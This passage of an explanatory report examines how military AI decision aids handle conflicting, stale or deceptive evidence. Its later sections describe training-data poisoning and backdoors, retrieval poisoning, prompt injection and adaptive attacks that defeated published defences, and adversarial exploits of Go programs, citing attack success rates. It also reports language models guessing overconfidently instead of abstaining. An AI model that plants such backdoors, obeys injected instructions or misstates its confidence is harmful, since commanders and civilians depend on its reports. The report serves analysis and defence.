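| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The two grades are meant to be independent, so a usually reliable agent can pass on an improbable rumour (B5) and an unreliable one can report something that other sources confirm (E1). In practice, people find the grades hard to separate. Baker, McKendry and Mace studied the ratings US Army personnel gave in a field exercise in 1968 and found that the letter and the number mostly matched, so the second grade added little.

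Readers also have trouble with mismatched grades. *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments, with 25 and 27 professional intelligence analysts. The analysts saw every combination of letter and number and judged how likely the information was to be accurate. The further apart the two grades were, the less the analysts agreed with one another, and the less consistent each analyst was when the same combination came up again. The code therefore works worst when the two grades differ, which is when grading source and content separately would be most useful.

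An AI aid that takes these grades as inputs has to turn them into numbers, but the code does not supply any, so one designer might treat B as 75 per cent and another as 90. F means that the source's reliability is unknown, but software that reads the letters as a scale from best to worst would rank an F source below one with a record of being wrong. The analysts in the experiments instead placed "cannot be judged" between the favourable and unfavourable grades.

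The code also gives its top grade for information to reports "confirmed by other sources". But agreement means little if one opponent controls all the sources, as the calculation about an attack in the north showed. Neither grade falls with time, so a target entry that deserved A1 when the Minab building was part of a naval base would still be marked A1 after the children moved in, unless somebody graded it again.

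### When the formula picks the answer nobody believes

Another family of methods can represent how much a source doesn't know. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, two American statisticians, developed it in the 1960s and 1970s, and it became popular in research on sensor fusion. Each source divides a total weight of 1 among the possibilities and can leave part of it uncommitted. A patrol that has some evidence of an attack in the north might put 0.6 on "north" and 0.4 on "north, centre or south". With ordinary probability, it would have to divide the 0.4 among the three.

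Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying each weight from one by each weight from the other. The product goes to whatever the two claims have in common. If they have nothing in common, as with "north" and "south", the rule throws the product away. It then scales up what is left so that the total is 1 again. In symbols, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the weights from the two sources and *K* is the sum of all the discarded products:

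*m*(A) = [sum of *m*₁(X) × *m*₂(Y) over all X and Y whose overlap is A] / (1 − *K*)

In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh, the mathematician who invented fuzzy logic, showed how badly this can go. His example involved two doctors and a diagnosis, but it works equally well for an attack. One source gives north 0.99 and centre 0.01. The other gives south 0.99 and centre 0.01. The products are:

| | South 0.99 | Centre 0.01 |
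|---|---|---|
| **North 0.99** | 0.9801 (discarded) | 0.0099 (discarded) |
| **Centre 0.01** | 0.0099 (discarded) | 0.0001 (centre) |

The discarded products add up to 0.9999. The remaining 0.0001 is all assigned to the centre, and dividing it by 1 − 0.9999 gives exactly 1. The combined result is therefore certainty that the attack will come in the centre, which both sources considered very unlikely. A commander who saw only this result would confidently move the defenders to the wrong place.

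Defenders of the rule reasonably reply that the mistake is in the zero weights, since hardly any military source can rule out a possibility completely. The first source gave the south no weight, which means it considered an attack there impossible, and the second did the same for the north. If both are right about what is impossible, only the centre remains. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the same numbers.

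Replacing each zero with 0.01 changes the result greatly. Suppose the first source gives north 0.98, centre 0.01 and south 0.01, and the second gives north 0.01, centre 0.01 and south 0.98. Dempster's rule then makes north and south 49.7 per cent likely each and the centre 0.5 per cent, whereas with the zeros it made the centre certain.

Designers can also change how the aid handles the conflict. Shafer proposed discounting, which reduces the weight of each source according to how far the staff trust it and moves the remainder to "undecided". Ronald Yager proposed keeping the contradictory products and counting all of them as undecided. A plain average is simpler still. For Zadeh's original numbers, the four methods give:

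| Method | North | Centre | South | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Dempster's rule, each source trusted 90% | 46.9% | 1.0% | 46.9% | 5.3% |
| Yager's rule | 0% | 0.01% | 0% | 99.99% |
| Plain average | 49.5% | 1.0% | 49.5% | 0% |

Discounting gives the most useful result here. It keeps both serious possibilities open, almost rules out the centre and leaves some doubt about everything. Yager's rule shows the conflict but loses the fact that each source favoured a specific answer. Averaging is sensible in this case, but it cannot build up confidence when good independent sources agree. If two sources are each 80 per cent sure, their average is still 80 per cent, whereas Bayes' rule would give 94 per cent from even starting odds.

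An aid that displayed a *K* of 0.9999 beside its answer would at least give the staff a reason to stop, but *K* measures more than conflict, so a high value doesn't always mean that the sources disagree. Two sources that both spread their weight equally over north, centre and south agree perfectly, yet their *K* is 0.67. An alarm set to go off at 0.6 would therefore sound even though neither source favoured any location.

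Dempster's rule also assumes that the sources are independent. If the patrol's report, which gives north a weight of 0.6, reaches the aid through two headquarters and the aid counts it as two reports, the weight on north rises to 0.84 even though the patrol saw nothing new.

### Language models with contradictory documents

Large language models use none of these rules unless someone builds them in, and no written rule sets out how a model resolves a conflict between retrieved documents. Given the intercept and the patrol report, a model could pick one without mentioning the other, or blend them and write that some of the tanks have left, which neither source reported. It could also point out the contradiction or decline to answer.

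The right response depends on why the sources disagree. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), Cattan and colleagues at Google collected 458 questions with the search results for each, and experts labelled why the results differed. A good answer uses the newer page if one is out of date, presents both views if researchers disagree, and leaves out a page that is false. The AI models tested often handled these conflicts badly. They did significantly better when instructed to reason explicitly about possible conflicts, but were still far from perfect.

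*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, also from 2025, by Wang, Prasad and colleagues, describes a harder test. Some questions had several correct answers, for example because two people shared a name, and the documents also included false and irrelevant material. The model had to give every correct answer and no false one. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, did this for 32.6 per cent of the questions. The score counts all failures equally, but omitting a true report about the bridge and repeating a false one could lead a commander to opposite mistakes.

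Adding outdated documents to current ones can make a model noticeably less accurate. Ouyang and colleagues found this with *HoH*, a 2025 benchmark of questions whose answers had changed over time. One likely reason is that retrieval selects documents for their relevance to the question, and an old report about a bridge is just as relevant as a new one. Unless the documents carry dates and the model uses them, it has no basis for preferring the new report.

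These experiments used general knowledge questions and models that are several generations old, so the error rates may not apply to the models in Maven today. The military problem is also harder because the newest information is less reliably the best. The latest version of an encyclopaedia page is usually the best one, but a headquarters may receive a rumour from an unreliable agent an hour after a careful patrol report, and a model that always relies on the latest document would choose the rumour.

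### Does confidence fall when evidence is missing?

An aid could make up for many of these weaknesses by becoming less confident when it has less information. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2025) sorted questions by whether the retrieved documents contained enough information to answer them. Large models did well when the documents were sufficient, but when they were not, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

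The most worrying result was for Gemma, a smaller Google model. It gave wrong answers to 10.2 per cent of the questions when it had no documents, and to 66.1 per cent when it had insufficient documents. Documents on the right subject seem to have made the model more likely to answer, even though they did not contain the answer. If a commander asks about the wood behind the far bank, an aid with many reports about the bank but none about the wood may therefore be more dangerous than an aid with no reports.

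More reasoning does not necessarily help a model recognise when it should not answer. For *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions. Many of the questions had no good answer because they lacked essential details, contained a false premise or depended on outdated information. Models trained to reason step by step were on average 24 per cent worse at declining to answer than comparable models without that training.

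Asking an aid for its confidence as a percentage is not a reliable way to find out whether it lacks an important report. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong and colleagues found that models asked to state their confidence mostly gave figures between 80 and 100 per cent, and that these figures were too high. If an aid answers "90 per cent" whether or not it has the decisive report, a commander cannot tell from the figure that the report is missing.

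*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) argues that common tests encourage language models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 20 per cent sure therefore gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. If tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1), and declining would be better.

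Staff can test whether their aid's stated confidence depends on the evidence without knowing how the aid works. They ask a question to which they know the answer, note the stated confidence, then remove the only document that supports the answer and ask again. If the aid gives the same answer with the same confidence, its confidence does not depend on the evidence. They can then put the document back with a date ten years in the past, or add a second document that contradicts it, and see whether the confidence changes.

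## How can an opponent manipulate what an AI aid takes in?

AI aids have trouble with old and contradictory documents even when nobody is trying to mislead them. An opponent can interfere at any point between the scene being observed and the commander's screen, but some points are much easier to reach than others. Troops defending a bridge can fool a drone's camera by putting something in front of it. They would have needed access to a developer's data, probably years before the battle, to corrupt the pictures used to train the camera's software to recognise tanks.

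| Stage | What an opponent might do at the bridge | Access the opponent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Park inflatable tanks on the far bank, or disguise the real ones | Control of the ground the sensor observes |
| Signal | Transmit fake radio traffic or false positions | A transmitter within range |
| Open sources | Publish many false reports that the bridge has collapsed | An internet connection |
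| Training data | Leave false or harmful material where a developer will collect it | A route into the data, through public web pages, a supplier or an insider |
| Retrieved documents | Plant a false report, or one with instructions for the aid | A route into a website or database the aid searches |

### Decoys and disguises

Russia has used decoys heavily in its air attacks on Ukraine since 2024. It mixes armed Shahed drones with unarmed foam or wooden drones, which carry a lens that makes them look like Shaheds on radar. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that decoys made up half the drones in these attacks. Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian air force spokesman, has put the share at about 40 per cent. The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

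At those prices, a decoy is useful even if it only leaves the defenders unsure. Suppose an interceptor costs $1 million and an armed drone would do $3 million of damage. Firing is worthwhile unless the defenders are more than two-thirds sure that the drone is a decoy. If half the drones are decoys and the aid cannot tell which, the defenders should fire at all of them, and half of their interceptors will be wasted on decoys.

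Ukraine has responded with much cheaper interceptors, such as the Sting, a drone that costs $2,500. With the same $3 million at stake, firing a Sting is worthwhile unless the defenders are more than 99.9 per cent sure that the target is a decoy. The aid may be no better at recognising decoys than before, but firing at one by mistake now costs little.

Disguise makes a real target look harmless. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes a test of this in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent six days teaching a camera system to detect US Marines by having them walk around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the camera without setting it off, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The software had only learned to recognize people walking, whereas a human guard would probably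 have noticed the box.

The test involved one early system, so it is weak evidence of how often today's systems would fail. There is also little public evidence of how decoys affect AI in war. Maurin, who served in a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine and now runs a company that makes decoys, has a commercial reason to claim that they fool software. But he describes their effect on automated classifiers as his proposal rather than something he has observed. He adds that a system trained on confirmed examples of a decoy will recognise it. A new decoy may therefore work best when it first appears, and forces can shorten the time it remains effective by photographing captured decoys and quickly retraining their software. Combining different types of sensor also helps, because a decoy that looks right on radar must then also look right on a thermal camera.

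### False signals

A false signal may deceive people, software or both. On 5 January 2025, the command post at Pokrovsk did not know whether Ukrainian or Russian troops held a trench that its men were due to occupy the next day. The staff knew that the Russians were listening to their radio, so Maurin radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone filmed two soldiers leaving a bunker there with an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, and searching the trench, which showed that the Russians held it.

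People fell for this call, but an aid that merges intercepted communications, as Maven does, would have taken in the same false message. The Russians' reaction also gave the Ukrainians the information they wanted. AI could make this problem worse, because a force that reacts faster to false signals lets its opponent learn sooner which ones work.

An opponent can also fake sound. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) reports that in December 2024, before an attack near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices. The attack then came from an unexpected direction and used only robots.

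An opponent can also fake ships' position data, because ships broadcast their positions by radio to avoid collisions and the system has no built-in way to check that a broadcast is genuine. In June 2021, tracking data showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed both ships in port at Odesa. Palantir's MetaConstellation takes in the same kind of signal. An aid that relied on such signals alone could have reported a serious provocation that never happened.

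Cryptography can solve part of this problem by letting a receiver check who sent a signal. It protects a force's own position reports well, but it cannot stop an enemy from putting false information in its own radio traffic, which is much of what intelligence staffs collect. The best check on enemy signals is a source that the opponent would have to falsify separately, such as the webcams at Odesa.

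### Flooding the web

Anyone can publish a false report, and software makes it easy to publish millions. *How to Make AI Tell the Truth*, from the American policy institute CEPA, reports that one Russian disinformation network published more than six million coordinated articles in a year. CEPA argues that AI systems are vulnerable to this because they are trained in a way that makes frequent claims count as credible. If so, a model may treat one network's articles as if they came from many independent sources.

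Researchers disagree about how well an opponent can get chatbots to repeat false claims by publishing them on websites. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims spread by Pravda, a pro-Russian network of about 150 websites. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33 per cent of their answers. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues reported in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* that only 5 per cent of answers from four chatbots contained disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda websites.

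NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote, and in some prompts it treated the claim as true or asked the chatbot to help spread it. Its result therefore does not show how often an ordinary user will receive propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues found that the chatbots cited the network mostly when reliable sources had published little on the subject. They concluded that gaps in the available information explained the problem better than deliberate manipulation of the models did.

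That explanation is less reassuring for a military staff than for the general public. Thousands of reliable pages discuss the causes of a war, but perhaps none discusses whether a particular bridge was damaged this morning. If the opponent published all the reports about the bridge, an aid that searches the web will find only those. Both studies are more than a year old, and the chatbots have changed since.

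Some Russian operations imitate the sources that people and AI systems tend to trust. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes fake think tanks and sites that copy Wikipedia's style. Most readers will forget a false story within days, but the page can stay online for years, where AI systems may retrieve it or learn from it.

During the war with Iran, the Tehran Times published what appeared to be a satellite image of damage to a US radar base in Qatar. According to The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine*, BBC Verify found that somebody had used Google's AI tools to alter a genuine satellite image of another location. The United States knew the condition of its own base, so the image was more likely to mislead governments and analysts who had no pictures of their own. Iranian-linked disinformation received more than 145 million views in under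 two weeks, but nobody has shown that it changed a military assessment.

The staff can limit the damage by counting independent publishers rather than articles, and by keeping web reports visibly separate from what their own sensors detected. They can also compare a new image with an older one of the same place. This would have exposed the Qatar image, which showed somewhere else.

### Poisoned training data

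Data poisoning means placing false or harmful material in the data an AI system learns from or retrieves. An attacker who targets training data often wants to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model behaves normally on any other input, so routine tests are likely to miss the backdoor.

Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data. That seemed to protect large models, because even a small percentage of their training text would be a huge amount to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model's training data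 included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make it produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data was enough for the attack to work on models of every size tested, though 100 did not work reliably. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

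The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. They trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share of the total. This result is more relevant to an armed force that adapts a commercial model with its own reports. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an opponent might infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of such infiltration less than that of poisoning web pages.

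The gibberish experiment was far from a practical attack on a headquarters. Staff would notice gibberish, and Anthropic says earlier work found it harder to plant more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. Further training on clean data also weakened a similar backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The team did not test whether backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant.

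In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and poisoned only the first stage of training. They then put the models through three clean stages to make them into agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands. The poisoning was meant to plant a backdoor that would make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

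The backdoor survived. With 0.1 per cent of the initial training data poisoned, success rates when the trigger was ordinary text were:

| Model size | Requests on which the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

These figures would be less alarming for a single use, because a success rate of 92.7 per cent over 32 attempts is compatible with an average of only about 8 per cent per attempt. But a busy headquarters might ask an aid thousands of questions, and an attacker may need only one success.

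The rate for the largest model was 92.7 per cent when the trigger was ordinary text, but only 10.5 per cent when it was a rare string of characters. Ordinary text was also easier for the attacker because the victim's own request supplied it, while a rare string would have to be planted in something the agent reads.

Testing the models' general ability would not have revealed the problem. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5 per cent on a set of standard tests after initial training, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean one. The poisoned agents almost never issued the attacker's command when no trigger was present.

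Together, the two studies make it harder to dismiss poisoning as impractical. The backdoor still worked some of the time in the 4-billion-parameter agent when poison made up one part in 200,000 of the training data. That is about 500,000 tokens (words and word fragments), close to the 420,000 or so in the earlier study's 250 documents. Both studies used much smaller models than the leading commercial ones. In the agent study, the attack succeeded more often in larger models, but three sizes are too few to show that the trend continues.

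### Can an opponent get into the training data?

These experiments began with the poisoned documents already in the data. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its survey of attacks that this is a standard assumption. How realistic it is depends on where the data come from.

Much of the data that language models take in comes from the public web, which attackers can easily access. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. The altered text would make up about 0.27 per cent of one widely used training set, nearly three times the share that Hu and colleagues poisoned. INSS, an Israeli security institute, points out that poisoning can enter through normal practices such as collecting public data and reusing shared models, so an attacker need not break into a protected system. Hershkovitz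 (2026) covers these threats for the institute in *Data Poisoning Primer*.

Training data for military image-recognition software is harder to tamper with because the most valuable pictures come from classified sensors. An opponent would probably need an insider or a supplier to mislabel them. However, it could influence some of the pictures without access to the database, because it controls how its vehicles look when a foreign satellite passes overhead. If an army always parks its launchers under a certain type of net in peacetime, the software might come to rely on the net to identify them. The army could then switch to a different net in wartime to make the launchers harder to recognize.

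Anthropic argues that attackers are limited mainly by access to the data, so needing fewer documents does not help them much. An attacker who could guarantee that one poisoned page would enter the training data could make that page longer. Defenders also have an advantage because they can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to an approach.

Developers can remove suspicious material before training, reduce its influence during training, or look for backdoors afterwards. According to the survey, defences after training generally need access to the model's internal workings and a small set of clean data. An armed force that rents a commercial model may lack this access and so have to rely on the supplier's checks.

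### Retrieved documents and planted instructions

An opponent can use retrieval to mislead a model even if its training was clean. The opponent has to get a document into something the aid searches, such as a website, an inbox or a shared database. Even a large number of genuine documents may not protect the model, because retrieval passes it only the few documents ranked most relevant. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues added five false texts per question to a database of millions and got the answer they wanted about 90 per cent of the time. They knew the questions in advance. An enemy would not, but could easily guess some of them, for example that a brigade attacking a bridge will ask about the bridge.

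An opponent can also plant instructions instead of false evidence. In this attack, called prompt injection, the opponent hides text in a document, and an AI system that reads it wrongly follows the text as a command. This can work because a language model receives the officer's request and the retrieved documents as one run of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are instructions it should follow. A planted instruction might make the model leave a unit out of its summary, even if every fact in the other documents is correct.

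Published success rates for these attacks depend heavily on how hard the testers try. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against planted instructions and related attacks. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time. They could attack repeatedly and see the results, which an enemy outside a classified network usually cannot do.

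An enemy can partly make up for this by planting more documents. If each one has a 1 per cent chance of working and the aid reads 100 of them, the chance that at least one works is 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. A defence that blocks 99 per cent of planted instructions may therefore not be enough for an aid that reads thousands of outside documents a day.

Limiting what the aid can do is safer than relying on it to ignore every planted instruction. If the aid has no permission to send messages or change records, a planted instruction cannot make it do either. The instruction could still distort the summary on the commander's screen, so the staff also need to see which documents the aid used, where each came from and when, and who handled it.

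An opponent with deeper access could change the records themselves. InternetUA's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US special operations forces, called protecting databases and intelligence systems from hostile AI agents a key challenge for the Pentagon. Such agents might alter information from the inside without anyone noticing. Bradley was describing a future threat, but he also said that AI hoaxes had already targeted his headquarters. The InternetUA article draws on Tucker's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), which also reports that officials expect AI to make the information environment even less transparent.

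### What armed forces plan to do to each other's AI

The Chinese military calls attacking an opponent's AI "counter-AI warfare". Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that its troops are learning to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed poisoned data into an opponent's systems, and to overload battlefield computers with noise. They also practise spotting when their own machines are wrong. The training therefore covers most of the steps between what sensors detect and what a commander sees on screen, but it doesn't show that the troops can do these things well against a modern opponent.

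American doctrine has traditionally aimed deception at people. Ryan and Singer quote its principle that deception normally uses the enemy's intelligence and surveillance system to get false information to a decision maker, and does not target the system itself. They describe deception more broadly, as an attempt to fool the human mind, the machines that people rely on, or both. Maurin wants doctrine to address the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision.

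A deceiver may need different decoys to fool an AI aid than to fool a person. A classifier might confidently label an object a tank when a human analyst would easily see that it is fake, and it might ignore a story that would persuade a general. If an aid filters reports before a person sees them, the deceiver may have to fool both, which could make some deceptions harder. But if people approve the aid's output without looking at the underlying images, the deceiver has to fool only the aid.

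The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should covertly corrupt the data behind its adversaries' military AI. The institute's *Year Ahead 2026* explains that once an armed conflict exists, the laws of war apply to data poisoning in broadly familiar ways, and an operation reasonably expected to cause injury or damage may count as an attack. The law is less clear before the fighting starts. This gap is serious because an attacker has to corrupt training data before the model learns from it, which will often be in peacetime.

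In their article on data corruption, Bresnick and Probasco write that military use of AI has spread well beyond the major powers. Even Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. They also warn that corrupted data could affect civilian users. An attacker who puts poisoned data on the public web can't easily control which models take it in, and these may include a hospital's, an ally's or the attacker's own. This risk might deter a country that relies on the same models as its enemy, but it would matter much less to a country that trains its own models on data it controls.

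### How much of this has happened in war?

The oldest methods are the best documented in public sources. Russia's decoy drones, Maurin's radio call and the fake satellite image are all real cases, but the known victims were people or air defences rather than AI aids that advise commanders. Most of the evidence on poisoned training data and planted instructions comes from experiments. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) warns that opponents are poisoning the models that defence analysts use, but says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered this in its own systems. It cites civilian researchers who found hostile content in the data behind widely used models, but this does not show that the content changed any model's answers to an analyst.

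The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that these attacks are rare. An armed force that found a backdoor in its targeting software would have good reasons to keep it secret, and a backdoor is hard to detect if nobody has triggered it.

A better reason for doubt is that the attacker may not know whether the attack has worked. The British deceivers of 1944 could read German messages and adjust their story. Someone who plants documents on the web to corrupt a military aid cannot easily tell whether the developer filtered them out, or whether an armed force chose that developer's model. The force may also replace the model, as the Pentagon did with Maven's language model in 2026. Replacement is only partial protection, since competing companies collect much of the same public text and could pick up the same planted documents. But a commander who planned an attack around a backdoor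 that might not exist would be taking a considerable risk.

A deceiver can more easily tell whether decoys and false signals are working, because it can watch how the enemy responds. They are also cheap, and they work on people as well as software. A headquarters with limited time should therefore check first whether its aid can be fooled by a single sensor, a cluster of web pages from one publisher or an unvetted document in its database. It can test all of these itself, but it will usually need the supplier's help to check the training data.

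## Can an AI aid recognise that it is being deceived?

Suppose the defenders of the bridge have put six inflatable tanks on the far bank, with a radio transmitter beside them. An AI aid could detect the deception in three ways. It might find a seam in a tank's hull in a single photograph. It might compare all the reports and find that six heavy vehicles seem to have reached the bank without leaving tracks. Or it might work out that the enemy gains if the brigade believes the bridge is strongly held, and treat signs of a strong defence more cautiously.

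An aid can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a program may be excellent at detecting edited photographs but have no model of why anyone would edit one. Another may predict the enemy's aims correctly and still treat an edited photograph as genuine.

### Programs that win games of bluff

The best evidence that AI can cope with a deceptive opponent comes from games. In 2019 Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat elite professionals at six-player poker. Stratego is closer to war. Each player has 40 pieces and cannot see the ranks of the opponent's pieces until two pieces meet, so a weak piece can advance as if it were strong. Stratego has 10⁵³⁵ possible states, compared with 10¹⁶⁴ for Texas Hold'em poker, according to Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*.

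Google DeepMind (2022) reported that its program DeepNash had reached the all-time top three on the largest online Stratego platform. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that far surpassed the best humans for a few thousand dollars. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes one that did the same in a real-time strategy game that hides much of the map. That program trained for seven days on four graphics processors and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

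In the game Diplomacy, players can also lie in words. They negotiate in private and then all move at once, so any promise may be false. Meta's program Cicero passed as a human in 40 games with 82 people, according to Axios' *Two new AI systems beat humans at complex games* (2022). It predicted each player's moves from the board and the messages, assuming that players mostly pursue their own interests. It therefore gave less weight to a promise if the player would gain by breaking it.

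Most of these programs learned by self-play, in which copies of a program play each other many times and training favours the moves that led to wins. A simplified poker hand shows why this produces strategies that take bluffing into account. The pot holds $100, and a player with either a winning hand or a worthless one bets another $100. The opponent must pay $100 for a chance at $200, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. If one copy bluffs more often, the other learns to always call, and if it bluffs less often, the other learns to fold, so the winning hands earn nothing extra. This pushes the two copies towards a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Here, a third of the bets are bluffs and the opponent calls half the time.

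The opponent in this example never works out whether a particular bet is a bluff. It calls half the time, which makes bluffing unprofitable on average. A commander can sometimes manage without knowing too, by choosing a deployment that works tolerably well whether or not the tanks are real.

But the poker calculation needs exact stakes and a complete list of the hands the other player might hold. Stratego also limits the uncertainty, because each player has a fixed set of 40 pieces and contact always reveals a piece's true rank. In war, an enemy can invent a new kind of decoy, and a patrol sent to inspect it may come back with a false report. An army also cannot replay the same war millions of times to learn which bluffs are common.

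Walsh, Menthe and colleagues tried to measure this gap in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (2021), a study for the US Air Force by the research organisation RAND. They rated games and military tasks on ten features that make a problem hard. Chess lacked six of them entirely. Managing the radar on an airborne warning aircraft had eight to a moderate or large extent, including clutter created by the enemy. The ratings are rough, since only one serviceperson scored each military task. More importantly, game programs rely on regularities that Walsh and colleagues expect both nature and the enemy to disrupt in war.

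In 2022 the US Army Research Laboratory still counted a simple feint among the problems that AI had not solved. *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)* (Hung, Hare and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which soldiers fire missiles through the left of two gaps so that the defenders will expect an attack there, and tanks then come through the right. The Stratego results suggest that this assessment is dated for games with fixed rules, but they are much weaker evidence about an enemy who can create new options, such as by opening a third gap.

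### The Go programs that lost to bad players

A program that beats every human may still be easy to fool. KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of games. The opponent did not play Go well, but it lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs without help from a computer.

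KataGo always had the location of every stone, but it misjudged a type of position that rarely came up when it played against itself and that amateurs easily learn to handle.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The first was training KataGo on examples of the attack, which its developer had already begun doing. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist. The third was a Go program that the researchers built on a different type of neural network. The first two largely stopped the attacks KataGo had trained against, but new attackers beat all three. The table includes figures from two companion pages, *Beyond the Board* (2024) and *Iterated adversarial training*. KataGo is already superhuman when it examines 64 positions per move.

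| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on examples | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, same attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, trained on further examples | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds, different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

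More computation helped greatly against some attacks, cutting one attacker's win rate from 81 to 4 per cent. But that attacker had needed less than 5 per cent of the computing power spent on the program it attacked. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original ring that look much alike to a human player.

This result qualifies the Stratego ones. Nobody can profitably exploit a player who follows an exact equilibrium in a two-player game, but *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash as aiming for an approximate equilibrium. KataGo also learned by self-play, and its training left a gap that no human had found in years of play. A military aid could have such a gap despite a good record against people, so testers would have to train an opponent to look for one.

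### Lies and forgeries

An aid that reads informants' reports could look for signs of lying in the wording. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled results from 3,653 programs that classify statements as true or deceptive. The programs' average accuracy was 74.4 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and people without special methods often do no better.

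That advantage is real but has hardly grown in 25 years. Large language models did about one percentage point worse than simple statistical models. Accuracy fell by up to 4.7 points when researchers tested a program on a different collection of statements. Only one in eight of the research reports used statements whose truth anyone could fully verify. The review covers work up to March 2025.

More recent models have not done better without training for the task. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) asked four language models to judge 700 statements from hotel reviews, court transcripts, opinions about friends and interviews with students who denied cheating. The models were right 54.6 per cent of the time, about the human level. The higher average in Loconte's review came largely from programs that had learned from labelled examples. Markowitz and Levine did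 not test the strongest models of late 2026.

Markowitz and Levine also instructed the models to follow one of seven theories of deception. The choice of theory made little difference to accuracy, which ranged from 51 to 59 per cent, but the models accepted 32 per cent of statements as true under one theory and 88 per cent under another. Giving the models passages from the research literature did not improve accuracy either. Telling an aid to watch for deception may therefore make it reject more reports, including true ones, which is similar to Heuer's worry about warning human analysts.

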